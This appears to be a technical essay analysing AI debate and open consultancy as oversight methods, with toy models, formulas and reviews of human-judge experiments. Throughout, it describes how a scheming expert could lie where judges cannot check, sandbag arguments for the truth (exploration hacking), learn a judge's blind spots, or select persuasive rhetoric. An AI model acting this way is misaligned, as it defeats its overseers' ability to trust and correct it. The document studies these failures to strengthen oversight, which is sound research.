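An expert that foresees all the noise knows which side would win the debate and picks it, so its accuracy equals that of a debate. With any less foresight, its accuracy is higher, as long as the truth advantage Δ is positive. But when Δ is small, a little foresight removes most of this benefit. At Δ/σ = 0.1, an expert that foresees 1 per cent of the noise variance lies on about a quarter of questions.

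If the judge in a debate averages n independent scores per side, the debate's accuracy is Φ(Δ√n/(σ√2)), which equals the accuracy of open consultancy when n = 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, the expert's choice is therefore as accurate as a debate in which the judge scores each side ten times. Open consultancy also removes noise that averaging repeated scores doesn't reduce, provided that the expert doesn't know about that noise when it chooses a side.

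The predictable share probably grows during training, because the expert learns something about the judge from every reward. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training a consultant to convince a judge model raised how often the judge accepted its position from 36 to 52 per cent. The consultant repeated itself more and used tactics that convinced this judge but not other models. Tactics that work equally well for both sides would raise m and leave an open consultant's choice unchanged. Tactics would do harm if they worked better for the false side on some questions and the expert learned which ones. At Δ/σ = 0.5, a rise in λ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers accuracy from 87 to 69 per cent.

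### When the falsehood is easier to defend

If Δ is negative, the same mechanism makes the expert lie. At Δ/σ = −0.5, a debate judge is right 36 per cent of the time. An open consultant is right 24 per cent of the time if it foresees a quarter of the noise, 13 per cent if it foresees a tenth, and never if it foresees none. Noise causes errors in debate when truth is easier to defend, but here it makes some verdicts correct that would otherwise be wrong. Open consultancy loses this accidental protection.

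At Δ = 0, a scheming expert can lie on every question without losing any reward, while a judge in an ordinary consultancy would be right half the time by chance. Roger accepts this but replies that anyone who knew a question was of this kind should decide at random without consulting the AI.

The difficulty is greater when a few such questions are mixed in with many ordinary ones. In the earlier example, Δ is 1.2 on nine-tenths of questions and −0.8 on the other tenth, with σ = 2. An expert that can tell the two kinds apart, but foresees no other noise, will tell the truth on nine-tenths of questions and lie on the rest. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for debate. On the tenth where Δ is negative, however, the expert is always wrong, while debate is right 39 per cent of the time. Which procedure is preferable depends on what those questions are about. If they include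 whether it is safe to give the AI more power, debate may be preferable despite its lower average accuracy.

### What it costs to average out the noise in training

In open consultancy, the expert can ignore noise when answering a question only because training has already averaged the noise out. The expert has to learn that true answers score higher, and the scores it learns from are noisy.

Suppose the judge scores n arguments for true answers and n for false ones. The true answers then have the higher average score with probability Φ(Δ√n/(σ√2)), which is also the accuracy of a debate scored n times per side. At Δ/σ = 0.1, 95 per cent confidence in training therefore takes 541 scored arguments per side, or 1,082 in all, as many as a repeated debate needs to settle a single question.

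Training an expert saves scorings when there are many questions. Settling a hundred questions by repeated debate would take about 108,200 scorings. A trained expert could answer all hundred after the original 1,082 if it learned that true answers score better and applied that to every question. Much of the saving would disappear if the truth advantage varied so much between topics that the expert had to learn each one separately.

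With repeated debates at 95 per cent accuracy, about five answers in a hundred are wrong, whereas training carries a 5 per cent chance that the false side happens to score higher and the expert learns to lie on every question. Reducing this chance to one in a thousand takes about 1,910 scored arguments per side. These figures assume a simple comparison of average scores, and real reinforcement learning is usually less efficient.

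Irving and colleagues suggested that debate training could use fewer human judgments if a model were trained to predict them and then judged most of the debates. The same could be done in open consultancy. The predictor smooths out one-off lapses in the verdicts it learned from, but its own mistakes are repeatable, so an expert that trains against it for long enough may learn to foresee them, which would raise λ. When Roger forecast that open consultancy would beat debate on a reading test, he excluded shortcuts that make the judge easier to imitate.

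All these calculations assume that wrong verdicts average out. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they do not. In its model, two debaters cooperate to learn which answers are true, but they see only the judge's verdicts. For any number d, there is a learning problem in which the debaters can limit themselves to d mistakes if the judge is reliable, but must make at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are corrupted. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess, k corrupted answers add only about k mistakes, plus some smaller terms. With d = 5 and k = 20, that is roughly 100 mistakes in debate compared with roughly 20 in ordinary online learning.

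One of their examples shows how the damage arises. The same answer is correct on every question. On each question the debaters can present four different pairs of arguments, and the judge gives the right verdict for three of them. Debaters who try pairs at random soon learn the correct answer, and their expected number of mistakes stays below nine however long they continue. Suppose that something then forces a third of the verdicts to be wrong. The judge is right in three-quarters of the remaining two-thirds, which is half of all cases. The verdicts are then no better than coin tosses, so the debaters can only guess. The corruption has reduced the truth advantage to zero, and no amount of averaging can restore it.

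### Keeping the training pressure on

A judge who sees that a trained expert is nearly always right may start to believe whatever it writes. The expert would then earn the maximum reward for any answer, so further training could not correct it. Roger therefore wants the judge to score each justification as if a coin toss had picked the side. The designers would train such a judge on questions that are similar to the real ones but have known answers. They would have an expert justify randomly assigned sides and reward the judge for recognising which sides are correct.

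Training also can't reward good arguments for the truth unless the AI makes them. A scheming expert might deliberately argue badly for true answers, a tactic that researchers call exploration hacking. If the physicist made its defence of "stays the same" 1.5 points worse, that defence would score 4.5 on average against 5 for "falls", and training would reinforce the lie. According to Roger, debate doesn't fully solve this problem, because an AI with an opponent won't necessarily try to beat it.

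He lists two more weaknesses that open consultancy shares with debate. An AI that can cause a catastrophe with a few actions may do so before training has corrected it. An AI may also become so persuasive that it can defend true and false answers equally well, in which case Δ falls to zero in the model.

### Reasoning whose outcome nobody knows in advance

Roger's third model illustrates another possible advantage of letting the expert choose. Suppose the question is whether a complicated mathematical statement is true, and the only way to find out is a long calculation with an unpredictable result. Language models often do better on such problems if they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought.

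An expert with an assigned side takes a risk if it calculates in front of the judge, because half the time the result will support the other side. For example, suppose the expert's reward is the probability the judge gives to its answer, and the judge gives 95 per cent to whatever answer an open calculation supports and 60 per cent to an answer defended by a polished argument without one. An expert with an assigned side averages 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.50 by calculating openly and 0.60 by arguing without a calculation, so it will leave the calculation out. An expert that can choose its side after calculating gets 0.95, so it does the calculation and reports the result.

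Roger suggests that a judge might reward an expert for starting a calculation whose result could support either side, as a sign of good faith. The advantage is greatest when the expert cannot reason in private. With a hidden scratchpad, an expert with an assigned side could do the calculation first and show it to the judge only if the result supported that side.

### Predicting the outcome of a debate

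Open consultancy lacks the main attraction of debate: each expert can point out mistakes in the other's case. Roger proposes a hybrid called distilled debate to get some of this back. The designers hold debates during training and train an expert to predict the winner. For a new question, they ask the expert which side would win and take that side as the answer, without holding the debate.

Suppose that the truth advantage is 0.1σ when the judge reads one argument alone, that replies raise it to 0.5σ in a debate, and that the expert can foresee a quarter of the noise in either case. Open consultancy is then right 56 per cent of the time, a single debate 64 per cent and distilled debate 76 per cent. Distilled debate does best because its prediction benefits from the replies and avoids most of the noise.

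A comment under the post notes that this kind of training has reduced noise in chess. In *Transcendence* (2024), for example, researchers trained models on games by players below a certain strength, and some of the models came to play better than any of those players. Such a model learns how often people choose each move in a given position. If it chose moves with the same frequencies, it would copy their blunders too. The researchers instead made it strongly favour the most common move, which was in effect a majority vote, so individual players' blunders were outvoted.

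The mathematical result in *Transcendence* covers a model that learns from a single player who makes mistakes uniformly at random. A predictor of debates needs the judges' errors to be similarly random. If judges consistently get some kind of question wrong, an accurate predictor will predict the wrong verdict on those questions.

Roger acknowledges that distilled debate gives people an answer without a transcript they could check, and that the debaters in training still have little reason to do long calculations openly because their sides are assigned. He therefore suggests a second hybrid, in which the judge of an ordinary debate also reads an open consultant's reasoning. A person then makes the final decision and can see the calculation, but this removes less of the noise than distilled debate does. The debaters might also argue about the consultant's reasoning in ways that do not help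 the judge find the truth.

### Whether debate training already lets the AI choose

Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 experiment with human judges, replied under Roger's post that the idea applies to debate as well as consultancy. He wrote that, in practice, the reward for winning a debate should also train whatever part of the system picks the answer. A model trained this way would choose the answer it predicted would win and defend it against the next most promising one. He called this "open" debate and thought it was the right comparison for open consultancy.

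The model supports him. An expert that chooses its side in a debate wins more often by defending the truth whenever Δ + p_c − p_i is positive, which is the same condition as in open consultancy. Its choices are therefore just as accurate, at Φ(Δ/(σ√(2λ))), or 100 per cent if it foresees none of the noise. The gap between 50 and 100 per cent in Roger's first model comes from comparing a judge's verdict on one debate with a choice made after long training, not from the difference between one argument and two.

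Training also takes a similar number of debates, although the expert needs more if it learns only who won each debate and not the scores.

Michael defended assigning sides by coin toss in his experiments as a way to measure, but he did not think anyone should use this form of consultancy to answer real questions. Roger replied that he had not considered debate as a reward signal and agreed that debate used this way would have the benefits of open consultancy. He said that ordinary consultancy is a useful "debugging baseline" for papers on how to make debate work, but that papers on how to use untrusted experts should compare debate with the best alternative.

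Michael and Roger disagreed more about reasoning before choosing a side. Michael thought a debater assigned a side could also reason first, by writing many chains of thought and searching for one that supported that side. Roger agreed that this works for the correct side but doubted that it works for the incorrect one. If a careful calculation goes wrong 5 per cent of the time, an expert assigned the false answer would have to write about twenty calculations before one supported it. The one it submitted would contain an error, so the expert might argue better without any calculation.

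Letting the model choose its side in a debate also doesn't guarantee that training finds the truth. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question, two answers and two possible arguments. One argument forces the judge to give the true answer, whatever the opponent replies. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge follows the opponent's reply. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses.

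If the opponent makes no effort and its replies happen to support the proposer, a proposer that starts with the false answer and the weak argument wins every round and never tries anything else. This happens a quarter of the time. An opponent that contests every answer prevents this, and the expected number of mistakes falls to at most 1.5. Lechner and colleagues show that the opponent has a reason to contest every answer if its training penalises only avoidable losses.

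### Whether convincingness depends on the procedure

Akbir Khan, who has run debate experiments with language models, raised a different objection in the same comment thread. Roger's analysis treats convincingness as a property of an argument, but Khan thinks the same argument can be more or less convincing in a debate than in a consultancy. For example, he says he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is irrational, which is true, or that it is rational, which is false. A judge who saw only one of these arguments might accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose, and the probabilities given to the two answers must add up to 1. The scores in separate consultancies don't have to.

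For open consultancy, however, the difference between the judge's scores for the two arguments matters more than their total. If the judge gives 0.90 to the argument that the root is irrational and 0.85 to the argument that it is rational, the judge is far too credulous, but an expert that has averaged out the noise still scores higher by arguing for the truth. The procedure fails only if the false argument scores at least as well, and Khan says he has no reason to believe it would score lower. He writes that non-experts will find it very hard to tell truth from lies when they hear only one side.

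He concludes that ordinary consultancy is better than open consultancy in the cases that worry him, because a scheming expert would use every opportunity to mislead. His comment describes these cases as c_i < c_c, which would mean the correct side is more convincing. The inequality must be backwards, since he has just said that both procedures work well when c_c > c_i.

We can add the effect of replies to the model by supposing that they increase the truth advantage in a debate from Δ to Δ + κ. A single debate is then more accurate than open consultancy when

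κ > Δ(1/√λ − 1)

If the expert foresees a quarter of the noise, replies have to at least double the truth advantage before a single debate becomes more accurate than open consultancy. If it foresees a tenth, replies have to more than triple the advantage. A single debate can do much better than open consultancy when Δ is negative and replies make the advantage positive. With Δ = −0.2σ, κ = 0.7σ and λ = 0.1, a single debate is right 64 per cent of the time and open consultancy 33 per cent. Michael's open debate, which uses the replies and averages out the noise, is right 87 per cent of the time. Replies can also favour the dishonest side, which makes κ negative.

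Some evidence supports each side on whether one-sided arguments favour the truth. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate helped the human participants but consultancy did not. They were right 51.25 per cent of the time before consultancy and 48.75 per cent after. This fits Khan's view, but the percentages would correspond to a group of about 80 people, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points, so the result is still compatible with a truth advantage of almost 0.5σ.

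*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment by Khan's group, in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and were less accurate as a result. This is bad for ordinary consultancy but does not show whether open consultancy has the same problem, because the same thing would happen if stronger consultants raised the scores of both sides equally. Roger had cited the experiment in his own favour, since consultants convinced the judge more often when they defended the correct answer.

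The truth may also have an advantage because of the expert rather than the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue in line with their own beliefs. If those beliefs are usually true, this contributes to Δ, although training a model to persuade might remove the effect.

Roger conceded in response that open consultancy will probably do less well than debate with very capable AIs, largely because replies matter, and that he may have overstated its superiority over ordinary consultancy. He thought that only experiments could show when replies become important and for which tasks. He still believed that designers should be able to identify the questions on which the judge has no useful signal, and avoid using the procedure there. This is difficult because measuring the sign of Δ directly requires known answers, so for questions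 that nobody can check, designers have to infer it from similar questions with known answers. At Δ/σ = 0.1, each class of question would need its own 541 scored arguments per side.

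## Weaknesses of the judge that the AI does not know about

Besides giving noisy scores, a judge can have a fixed weakness, such as not knowing a language. Roger uses a second toy model to argue that open consultancy can still lead to the truth if the expert does not know about the weakness.

### A judge who reads only Spanish

Roger bases the model on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts that researchers often use in debate experiments. The expert has the whole text and supports its answer with quotations. In the model the judge can read only Spanish, while nearly all the quotations are in other languages. Roger makes three assumptions:

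- A Spanish quotation that supports the correct answer makes the judge certain of that answer.
- A quotation in any other language tells the judge nothing, so the judge gives each answer 50 per cent.
- The expert does not know that the judge reads only Spanish. As far as it can tell, the judge recognises the correct answer on some questions and not on others, at random.

Let p be the fraction of questions with Spanish texts. In a debate, the judge picks the correct side on all of these and guesses on the rest, so

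debate accuracy = p + (1 − p)/2 = ½ + p/2

If one text in fifty is in Spanish, p is 0.02 and debate is right 51 per cent of the time.

In open consultancy, an expert that defends the truth earns 1 on Spanish texts and 0.5 on the others, an average of 0.51. Roger's assumptions do not cover a Spanish quotation that supports the incorrect side. If the judge sees through it and gives that side no chance, a lie earns 0 on Spanish texts and 0.5 on the others, an average of 0.49. If the quotation fails to persuade and leaves the judge at 50 per cent, a lie earns 0.50. The truth earns slightly more in both cases. Since the expert cannot tell which questions the judge can check, an expert that maximises its reward will tell the truth every time, even about the 98 per cent of texts that the judge cannot read.

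Ordinary consultancy does as well as debate here if the judge can recognize false quotations in Spanish. The judge then needs only one argument to find the answer about a Spanish text, and a second argument doesn't help with other texts because the judge can't read it. Adding more judges who read only Spanish wouldn't help either, but one colleague who reads French could settle all the French questions.

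How quickly the expert learns that true answers do better depends on how the judge expresses uncertainty. If the judge answers "50 per cent" to every unreadable argument, only arguments in Spanish get a different score, so one of them is enough to show which side does better. There is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 149 scored arguments is in Spanish, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. If the judge has to accept or reject each argument and tosses a coin when unable to read it, true answers are accepted 51 per cent of the time and false ones 49 per cent. The expert then needs about 3,380 verdicts on each side for the true side to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead.

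The more informative scores may also reveal the weakness to the expert. Of the 149 arguments, about three would concern Spanish texts, and the rest would all have a score of exactly 50 per cent. An expert that compared the scores with the texts might soon guess what the judge can read.

### When the expert recognises the weakness

Suppose the expert can identify a share q of the texts that the judge cannot read. On these texts both answers earn 0.5, so training gives the expert no reason to prefer either one. A hostile expert can lie on all of them without losing any reward. On all other texts it still has to tell the truth, in case the judge can check. Its worst-case accuracy is therefore

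1 − q(1 − p)

The accuracy of debate has the same form, 1 − ½(1 − p), because the judge guesses on the unreadable questions and gets half of them wrong. In the worst case, open consultancy is less accurate than debate once q exceeds one half, for any p below 1.

| Share of unreadable texts that the expert recognises (q) | p = 0.02 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
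| 0.25 | 75.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.5 (same as debate) | 51% | 65% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 26.5% | 47.5% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 70% |

These figures depend on the expert's motives as well as its knowledge. An expert that picked a side at random whenever both sides gave it the same reward would be right with probability 1 − q(1 − p)/2, which is never lower than the accuracy of debate. An expert that preferred to be honest would always be right.

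In this calculation, the expert "recognises" an unreadable text only if it is certain that the judge cannot read it. If it is 99 per cent sure that the judge cannot read a text and 1 per cent sure that the judge can, telling the truth still earns it 0.505 on average and lying earns it 0.495. A perfect maximiser would tell the truth for the extra 0.01, but real training may be too noisy for an expert to learn from such a small difference.

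The designers can widen the gap if they know the judge's weakness. Suppose they have a random one in twenty of the foreign texts translated for the judge after the expert has committed to a side. The average reward is then 0.525 for telling the truth and 0.475 for lying, even on texts the expert knows are foreign, so the truth again gets a higher reward on every question. The same translations would raise the accuracy of debate only from 51 to about 53 per cent. But someone first has to notice that language is the problem, and for most weaknesses of a judge nobody has worked out what the equivalent of a translation would be.

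In 2024, Roger expected that without special training, the models of the time would be relatively bad at predicting when the wrong answer would be easier to defend, which means that q would be small. AI systems have become much more capable since then. An expert also does not need to have met the judge to know that few people read Lojban or understand the law of evidence.

### A judge who is misled

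So far the judge has been blind to some arguments but never misled by them. Now suppose the judge sees the truth on a fraction p of questions, falls for the false answer on a fraction b, and guesses on the rest. Then

debate accuracy = p + (1 − p − b)/2 = ½ + (p − b)/2

An expert that cannot tell these kinds of questions apart earns ½ + (p − b)/2 on average by telling the truth and ½ − (p − b)/2 by lying, so it always tells the truth if p > b and always lies if p < b.

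With p = 0.3 and b = 0.2, debate is right 55 per cent of the time and open consultancy is right 100 per cent of the time. If we swap the two values, debate is right 45 per cent of the time and open consultancy is never right. The swap lowers the accuracy of debate by ten points, but it turns an expert that always tells the truth into one that always lies, even though its motives are the same in both cases.

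The effect of knowing the judge's weaknesses is less simple than in the Spanish model.

| | p = 0.3, b = 0.2 | p = 0.2, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 55% | 45% |
| Open consultancy, expert cannot tell the questions apart | 100% | 0% |
| Open consultancy, expert recognises only the questions on which the judge falls for the falsehood | 80% | 70% |
| Open consultancy, hostile expert recognises every kind of question | 30% | 20% |

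An expert that recognises the questions on which the judge is misled will lie about those and tell the truth about the others. This knowledge lowers the expert's accuracy from 100 to 80 per cent when p is greater than b, but raises it from 0 to 70 per cent when b is greater than p, because the expert stops lying on questions where a lie doesn't benefit it. The worst result for p = 0.3 comes from a hostile expert that also recognises when the judge is guessing, since it can then lie about everything except the questions the judge can answer.

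Designers who want to use open consultancy therefore need to know whether p is greater than b. They would have to infer this, like the sign of Δ, from similar questions with known answers. With p = 0.3 and b = 0.2, about 133 questions would give a 95 per cent chance that the true side came out ahead. With p = 0.21 and b = 0.20, the same chance would require about 11,100. Even then, a weakness nobody has noticed may be missing from the test questions.

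### Persuasive rhetoric in detective-story debates

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) studied whether debaters can mislead human judges through the style of their arguments. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one language model accused the real culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers had been most inclined to blame. Each side first presented facts from the story, then made its case, then replied to its opponent. The debaters had to stick to the facts of the story but could interpret them freely.

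For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and sixteen versions in which one side used rhetoric aimed at a known human bias. The four kinds of rhetoric exploited the pull of first impressions, the tendency to overlook faulty reasoning, respect for technical language, and the assumption that a longer argument is better. Each kind appeared in two versions on the culprit's side and two on the innocent suspect's side. The four stories gave 68 debates in total.

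The analysis excluded 31 of the 400 people recruited online, nearly all because they had read too fast. The remaining 369 each judged one debate and received a small bonus if they named the real culprit. The rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

That figure is half the difference between a side's win rate when it used the rhetoric and its win rate when its opponent did. The side that spoke first won 67 per cent of verdicts when it used the rhetoric and 50 per cent when its opponent did. But in the plain debates it won 71 per cent, slightly more than when it used the rhetoric. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this may be chance, but it means that the evidence that the rhetoric had an effect comes mainly from the debates in which the second speaker used it.

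The estimated effects of the four kinds of rhetoric ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and Liu and colleagues found no evidence that one kind worked better than another. About 75 people judged each kind, too few to detect an effect of this size reliably. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these kinds of rhetoric, taken together, can sway people, but does not show which kinds do.

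The researchers also screened the debates before showing them to people, by giving each one to six AI judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They kept a debate only if its rhetoric had moved at least one AI judge toward the side that used it and none away from that side, and they rewrote the others until they passed. Unscreened rhetoric would probably have had a smaller effect. But training an AI system to win debates would do some of the same screening, because training reinforces whatever works. The screening also suggests how an expert could learn about a human judge's weaknesses without access to the judge, by testing arguments on other AI models. The experiment doesn't show how much the screening helped, because people saw no rhetoric that had failed it.

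The results are less informative about real debates because the researchers added rhetoric to one side but left the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate. The opponent answered the claims but could not point out that an argument was padded or that its reasoning was faulty. An opponent who could do this might have reduced the effect of the rhetoric.

### From rhetoric to false answers

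The 8.6 points do not estimate b, the fraction of questions on which the judge falls for the falsehood, because the rhetoric appeared equally often on the side of the truth, where it led people to the right answer. Suppose the judge is right 55 per cent of the time in a plain debate. Accuracy falls to 46.4 per cent if only the false side uses rhetoric worth 8.6 points, but stays at 55 per cent if both sides use it and the effects cancel out.

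As with other persuasive tactics, rhetoric would make an open consultant lie only if it helped false answers more than true ones, by enough to cancel the true answer's advantage. This could happen if the true answer already had strong evidence and so gained little from rhetoric. The 8.6-point figure pools true and false answers, so it does not show whether rhetoric helps false answers more.

The judges' accuracy is more worrying than the effect of the rhetoric. From the figures Liu and colleagues give, about 52 per cent of verdicts named the real culprit, with a margin of error of about five points. In the model this makes p − b about 0.04, give or take 0.1, so its sign is unknown. An expert that chose sides in debates like these and could not tell the stories apart might learn always to accuse the culprit or always to accuse the innocent suspect. The stories were a hard test because the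 researchers had picked the innocent suspect who looked most guilty.

An average near 50 per cent could mean that people were guessing on most questions, or that they were right on some and misled on others. The results for individual stories suggest the second explanation. Among participants who explained their verdicts, 72 per cent were right about one story, 66 and 51 per cent about two others, and 29 per cent about the last. If each story stood for a class of questions that the expert could recognise, the expert would earn more by lying about questions in the last class.

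A story about a stolen diamond necklace shows how people went wrong. The thief was a guest whose pointed heels had left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect was a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 participants who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right. Of the other 16, 4 were right, and many of those 16 had reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. Everyone was given the same two cases, but the pockets misled only some people. Relying on physical evidence did not help in every story, and in one other the people who did so did slightly worse than the rest.

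Participants were right more often when the culprit's side spoke first (63 per cent) than when it spoke second (41 per cent). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker. However, each story had a fixed speaking order, and the culprit's side spoke first in two of the four stories, so people may have found those two easier. The six AI judges did worse on those two in the plain debates, giving 5 correct verdicts out of 12, compared with 8 out of 12 on the other two. This makes an effect of speaking order on people somewhat more plausible, but four stories are too few to establish it.

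Warning judges about rhetoric might not be enough. After giving their verdicts, 55 per cent of the people who had read a debate with added rhetoric reported noticing bias, but so did 49 per cent of those who had read a plain debate. Only 30 per cent could say which side had used the rhetoric. These people were less likely than the others to have voted for that side (48 per cent compared with 63 per cent), though this may be partly because people are slower to see bias in a side they have just voted for. The people who identified the side were no more accurate about the culprit. Neither familiarity with the bias nor experience with debates protected people, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

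Liu and colleagues told the debaters which rhetoric to use, and they did not study whether AI systems would discover it through training.

### Judges who expect the AI to be right

An expert's reputation can also mislead a judge. *Confirmation bias* is named after people's tendency to look for, and give more weight to, information that supports what they already believe. In its main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. For each question, they first estimated the probability of each answer. They then read an answer and explanation from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right. After researching the question online for about twenty minutes without AI help, they gave their final probabilities.

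GPT-4 was right on 75 per cent of the questions, and participants who read its answers were right on 74 per cent. Half of the participants also received a checklist GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They were right on 73 per cent, no better than the others. Ten more people who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer were also right on 73 per cent, and two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

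These averages alone do not prove that the participants reasoned badly, because careful judging and blind trust give almost the same results when the expert is usually right and the evidence is weak. Suppose a judge knows that the expert is right three times in four and can tell good arguments from bad with Δ/σ = 0.5. The judge does best by accepting 99.3 per cent of correct answers and 97.4 per cent of incorrect ones. This gives an accuracy of 75.1 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for a judge who always agrees without reading.

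After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. A person who weighed evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer. Participants who were offered 15 dollars for each correct answer showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that people's confidence rose whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, whether or not it bore on the conclusion. Alternatively, questions that mislead an AI model may also mislead people who search the web, even if they haven't seen the model's answer. The group that saw no AI answer was too small to rule this out.

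Trust of this kind weakens the training signal, though it doesn't directly favour lies. A judge with Δ/σ = 0.5 who treated both answers as equally likely would accept 60 per cent of true answers and 40 per cent of false ones, a gap of 20 points. For the judge who expects the expert to be right three times in four, the gap is about 2 points. It would take about 33 verdicts per side with the neutral judge, and about 250 with the trusting one, to give true answers a 95 per cent chance of being accepted more often than false ones.

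This is why Roger wants judges to score arguments as if a coin toss had picked the side, and the experiment suggests that people may find this difficult. In a comment on Roger's post, Julian Michael suggested concentrating supervision on cases where the expert makes mistakes. The judge would then have good reason to treat both answers as about equally likely. The designers would need a way to find those cases without already knowing the answers.

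Trust can also make oversight look more effective than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a language model did better on difficult questions than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses their transcripts and finds that, on tests of factual knowledge, longer conversations with the model were associated with more wrong answers. Some people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If a judge knows 20 per cent of the answers and the model is right on 75 per cent of the others, this strategy gives an accuracy of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 80 per cent, better than the model alone. If a hostile model lied about everything the judge did not know, the judge's accuracy would fall to 20 per cent.

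Showing people both sides may counter some of this trust. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right on 75 per cent when asked directly. People who only talked to the model were right on 69 per cent, and people who first read an argument for each answer were right on 73 per cent, a difference too small to show an overall benefit. But the people who read the arguments relied on the model less. Talking to it multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for the others. They were also right more often on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

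The researchers stress that these results concern the simple procedures they tested and are only weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. Neither experiment included a multi-round debate, and both used models that are now old.

A judge in a debate may have the same bias if it is clear which side the AI favours. *Confirmation bias* recommends that judges begin with no opinion and do not know which answer the AI would give if asked directly. These conditions are easy to arrange for a question about Lojban grammar, but much harder when the question is whether a highly capable AI shares its developers' goals. Everyone knows what the AI would answer, and the judge may already be inclined to believe the AI because it is right about so much else.

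## What happens when arguments are selected to persuade

An AI system can easily write many arguments and show the judge only the most convincing one. In best-of-N, an expert writes N arguments for its side, a model of the judge scores them, and the expert submits the highest-scoring one. Suppose at first that this model predicts the judge's scores perfectly and that the noise is independent across arguments.

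In a debate where both sides do this, the judge compares the best of N scores for the correct side with the best of N for the incorrect side. The best of N scores is below a given value only if all N are, so its distribution is the original one raised to the power N. With normal noise this gives

debate accuracy = N ∫ Φ(x + Δ/σ)^N Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x. The integral has no simple solution when N is large, but a computer can evaluate it. The table shows the results for Δ/σ = 0.5.

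| | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far the best score lies above its side's average, on average | 0 | 1.77σ | 2.83σ |
| Standard deviation of the best score | σ | 0.54σ | 0.39σ |
| Debate accuracy | 64% | 75% | 83% |
| Consultancy accuracy, original threshold | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Consultancy accuracy, threshold reset for each N | 60% | 68% | 75% |

Selection raises both sides' scores by the same amount on average, so the truth advantage stays at 0.5σ. But the selected scores vary less, because the best of 16 arguments is rarely clumsy by bad luck, as a single argument may be. The correct side therefore wins more often.

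The improvement is slow, and reaching 95 per cent accuracy would take tens of millions of arguments per side. If all the noise were new each time an argument was scored, averaging 22 scores of a single argument per side would be enough. Selection also strengthens the side that already has the advantage, even when that side is wrong. In a blind spot where Δ/σ is −0.5, debate accuracy falls from 36 per cent at N = 1 to 25 per cent at N = 16 and 17 per cent at N = 256.

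Selection improves accuracy less when the model of the judge is imperfect. Suppose the model captures half of the noise variance, and the other half comes from the judge's mood or from features of the question that affect all N arguments alike. Selection then reduces only the half that the model captures. Debate accuracy rises from 64 to 67 per cent at N = 16 and cannot exceed Φ(0.5), or 69 per cent.

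Best-of-N also changes open consultancy. If the expert in Roger's first model writes 16 arguments for each side and then chooses the side with the highest-scoring argument, it has seen all the noise before choosing. Its accuracy falls from 100 per cent to 75 per cent, the same as in a debate with N = 16. To keep the benefit of open consultancy, the designers would have to make the expert choose a side before it writes.

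### A judge who keeps the old standard

On the ten-point scale from the ice cube example, the best consultancy threshold for a single argument is 5.5. At N = 16, the average score is about 8.5 for a false answer and 9.5 for a true one. A judge who still uses 5.5 accepts nearly everything and so is right only half the time.

Accuracy falls quickly as the consultant writes more arguments to choose from. It is still 60 per cent at N = 2, but drops to 55 per cent at N = 4 and 51 per cent at N = 8. The loss comes from poor calibration, because the judge can still tell good arguments from bad. If the judge's threshold rises to about 8.8, accuracy at N = 16 is 68 per cent, higher than it was without selection. A judge who knows how many arguments the consultant wrote can avoid the loss by adjusting the threshold, but one who does not know may take an excellent argument as a sign of truth when it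 only reflects the number of arguments written.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) studies judges who adjust for selection. One example is the French *agrégation*, an examination for teachers in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer. The examiner knows that candidates pick their better subject and marks accordingly. Whether the choice makes the marks more or less informative depends on how the noise is distributed. With normal noise, showing the examiner the best of several performances always helps. With exponential noise, where most performances cluster just above a floor and a few are much better, it always hurts. With Gumbel noise, which follows a skewed bell curve, it makes no difference, because taking the best of N adds the same constant to every score and leaves the spread unchanged.

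For exponential noise with Δ/σ = 0.5, a consultancy judge with the best threshold is right 70 per cent of the time at N = 1 and 59 per cent when N is very large. In debate, the judge's accuracy falls from 70 to 62 per cent. Exponential noise has a minimum value, so a score too low for a true argument must belong to a false one. Much of the information in a single score comes from these low scores, and selection removes them.

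### How the result depends on rare, very convincing arguments

When N is large, the outcome depends on how often each side produces an exceptionally convincing argument. With normal noise and Δ/σ = 0.5, a true argument is 2.9 times as likely as a false one to score more than 2σ above m, and 7.3 times as likely to score more than 4σ above m. The further selection reaches into the tail, the stronger the evidence the winning argument's score provides about which side is correct.

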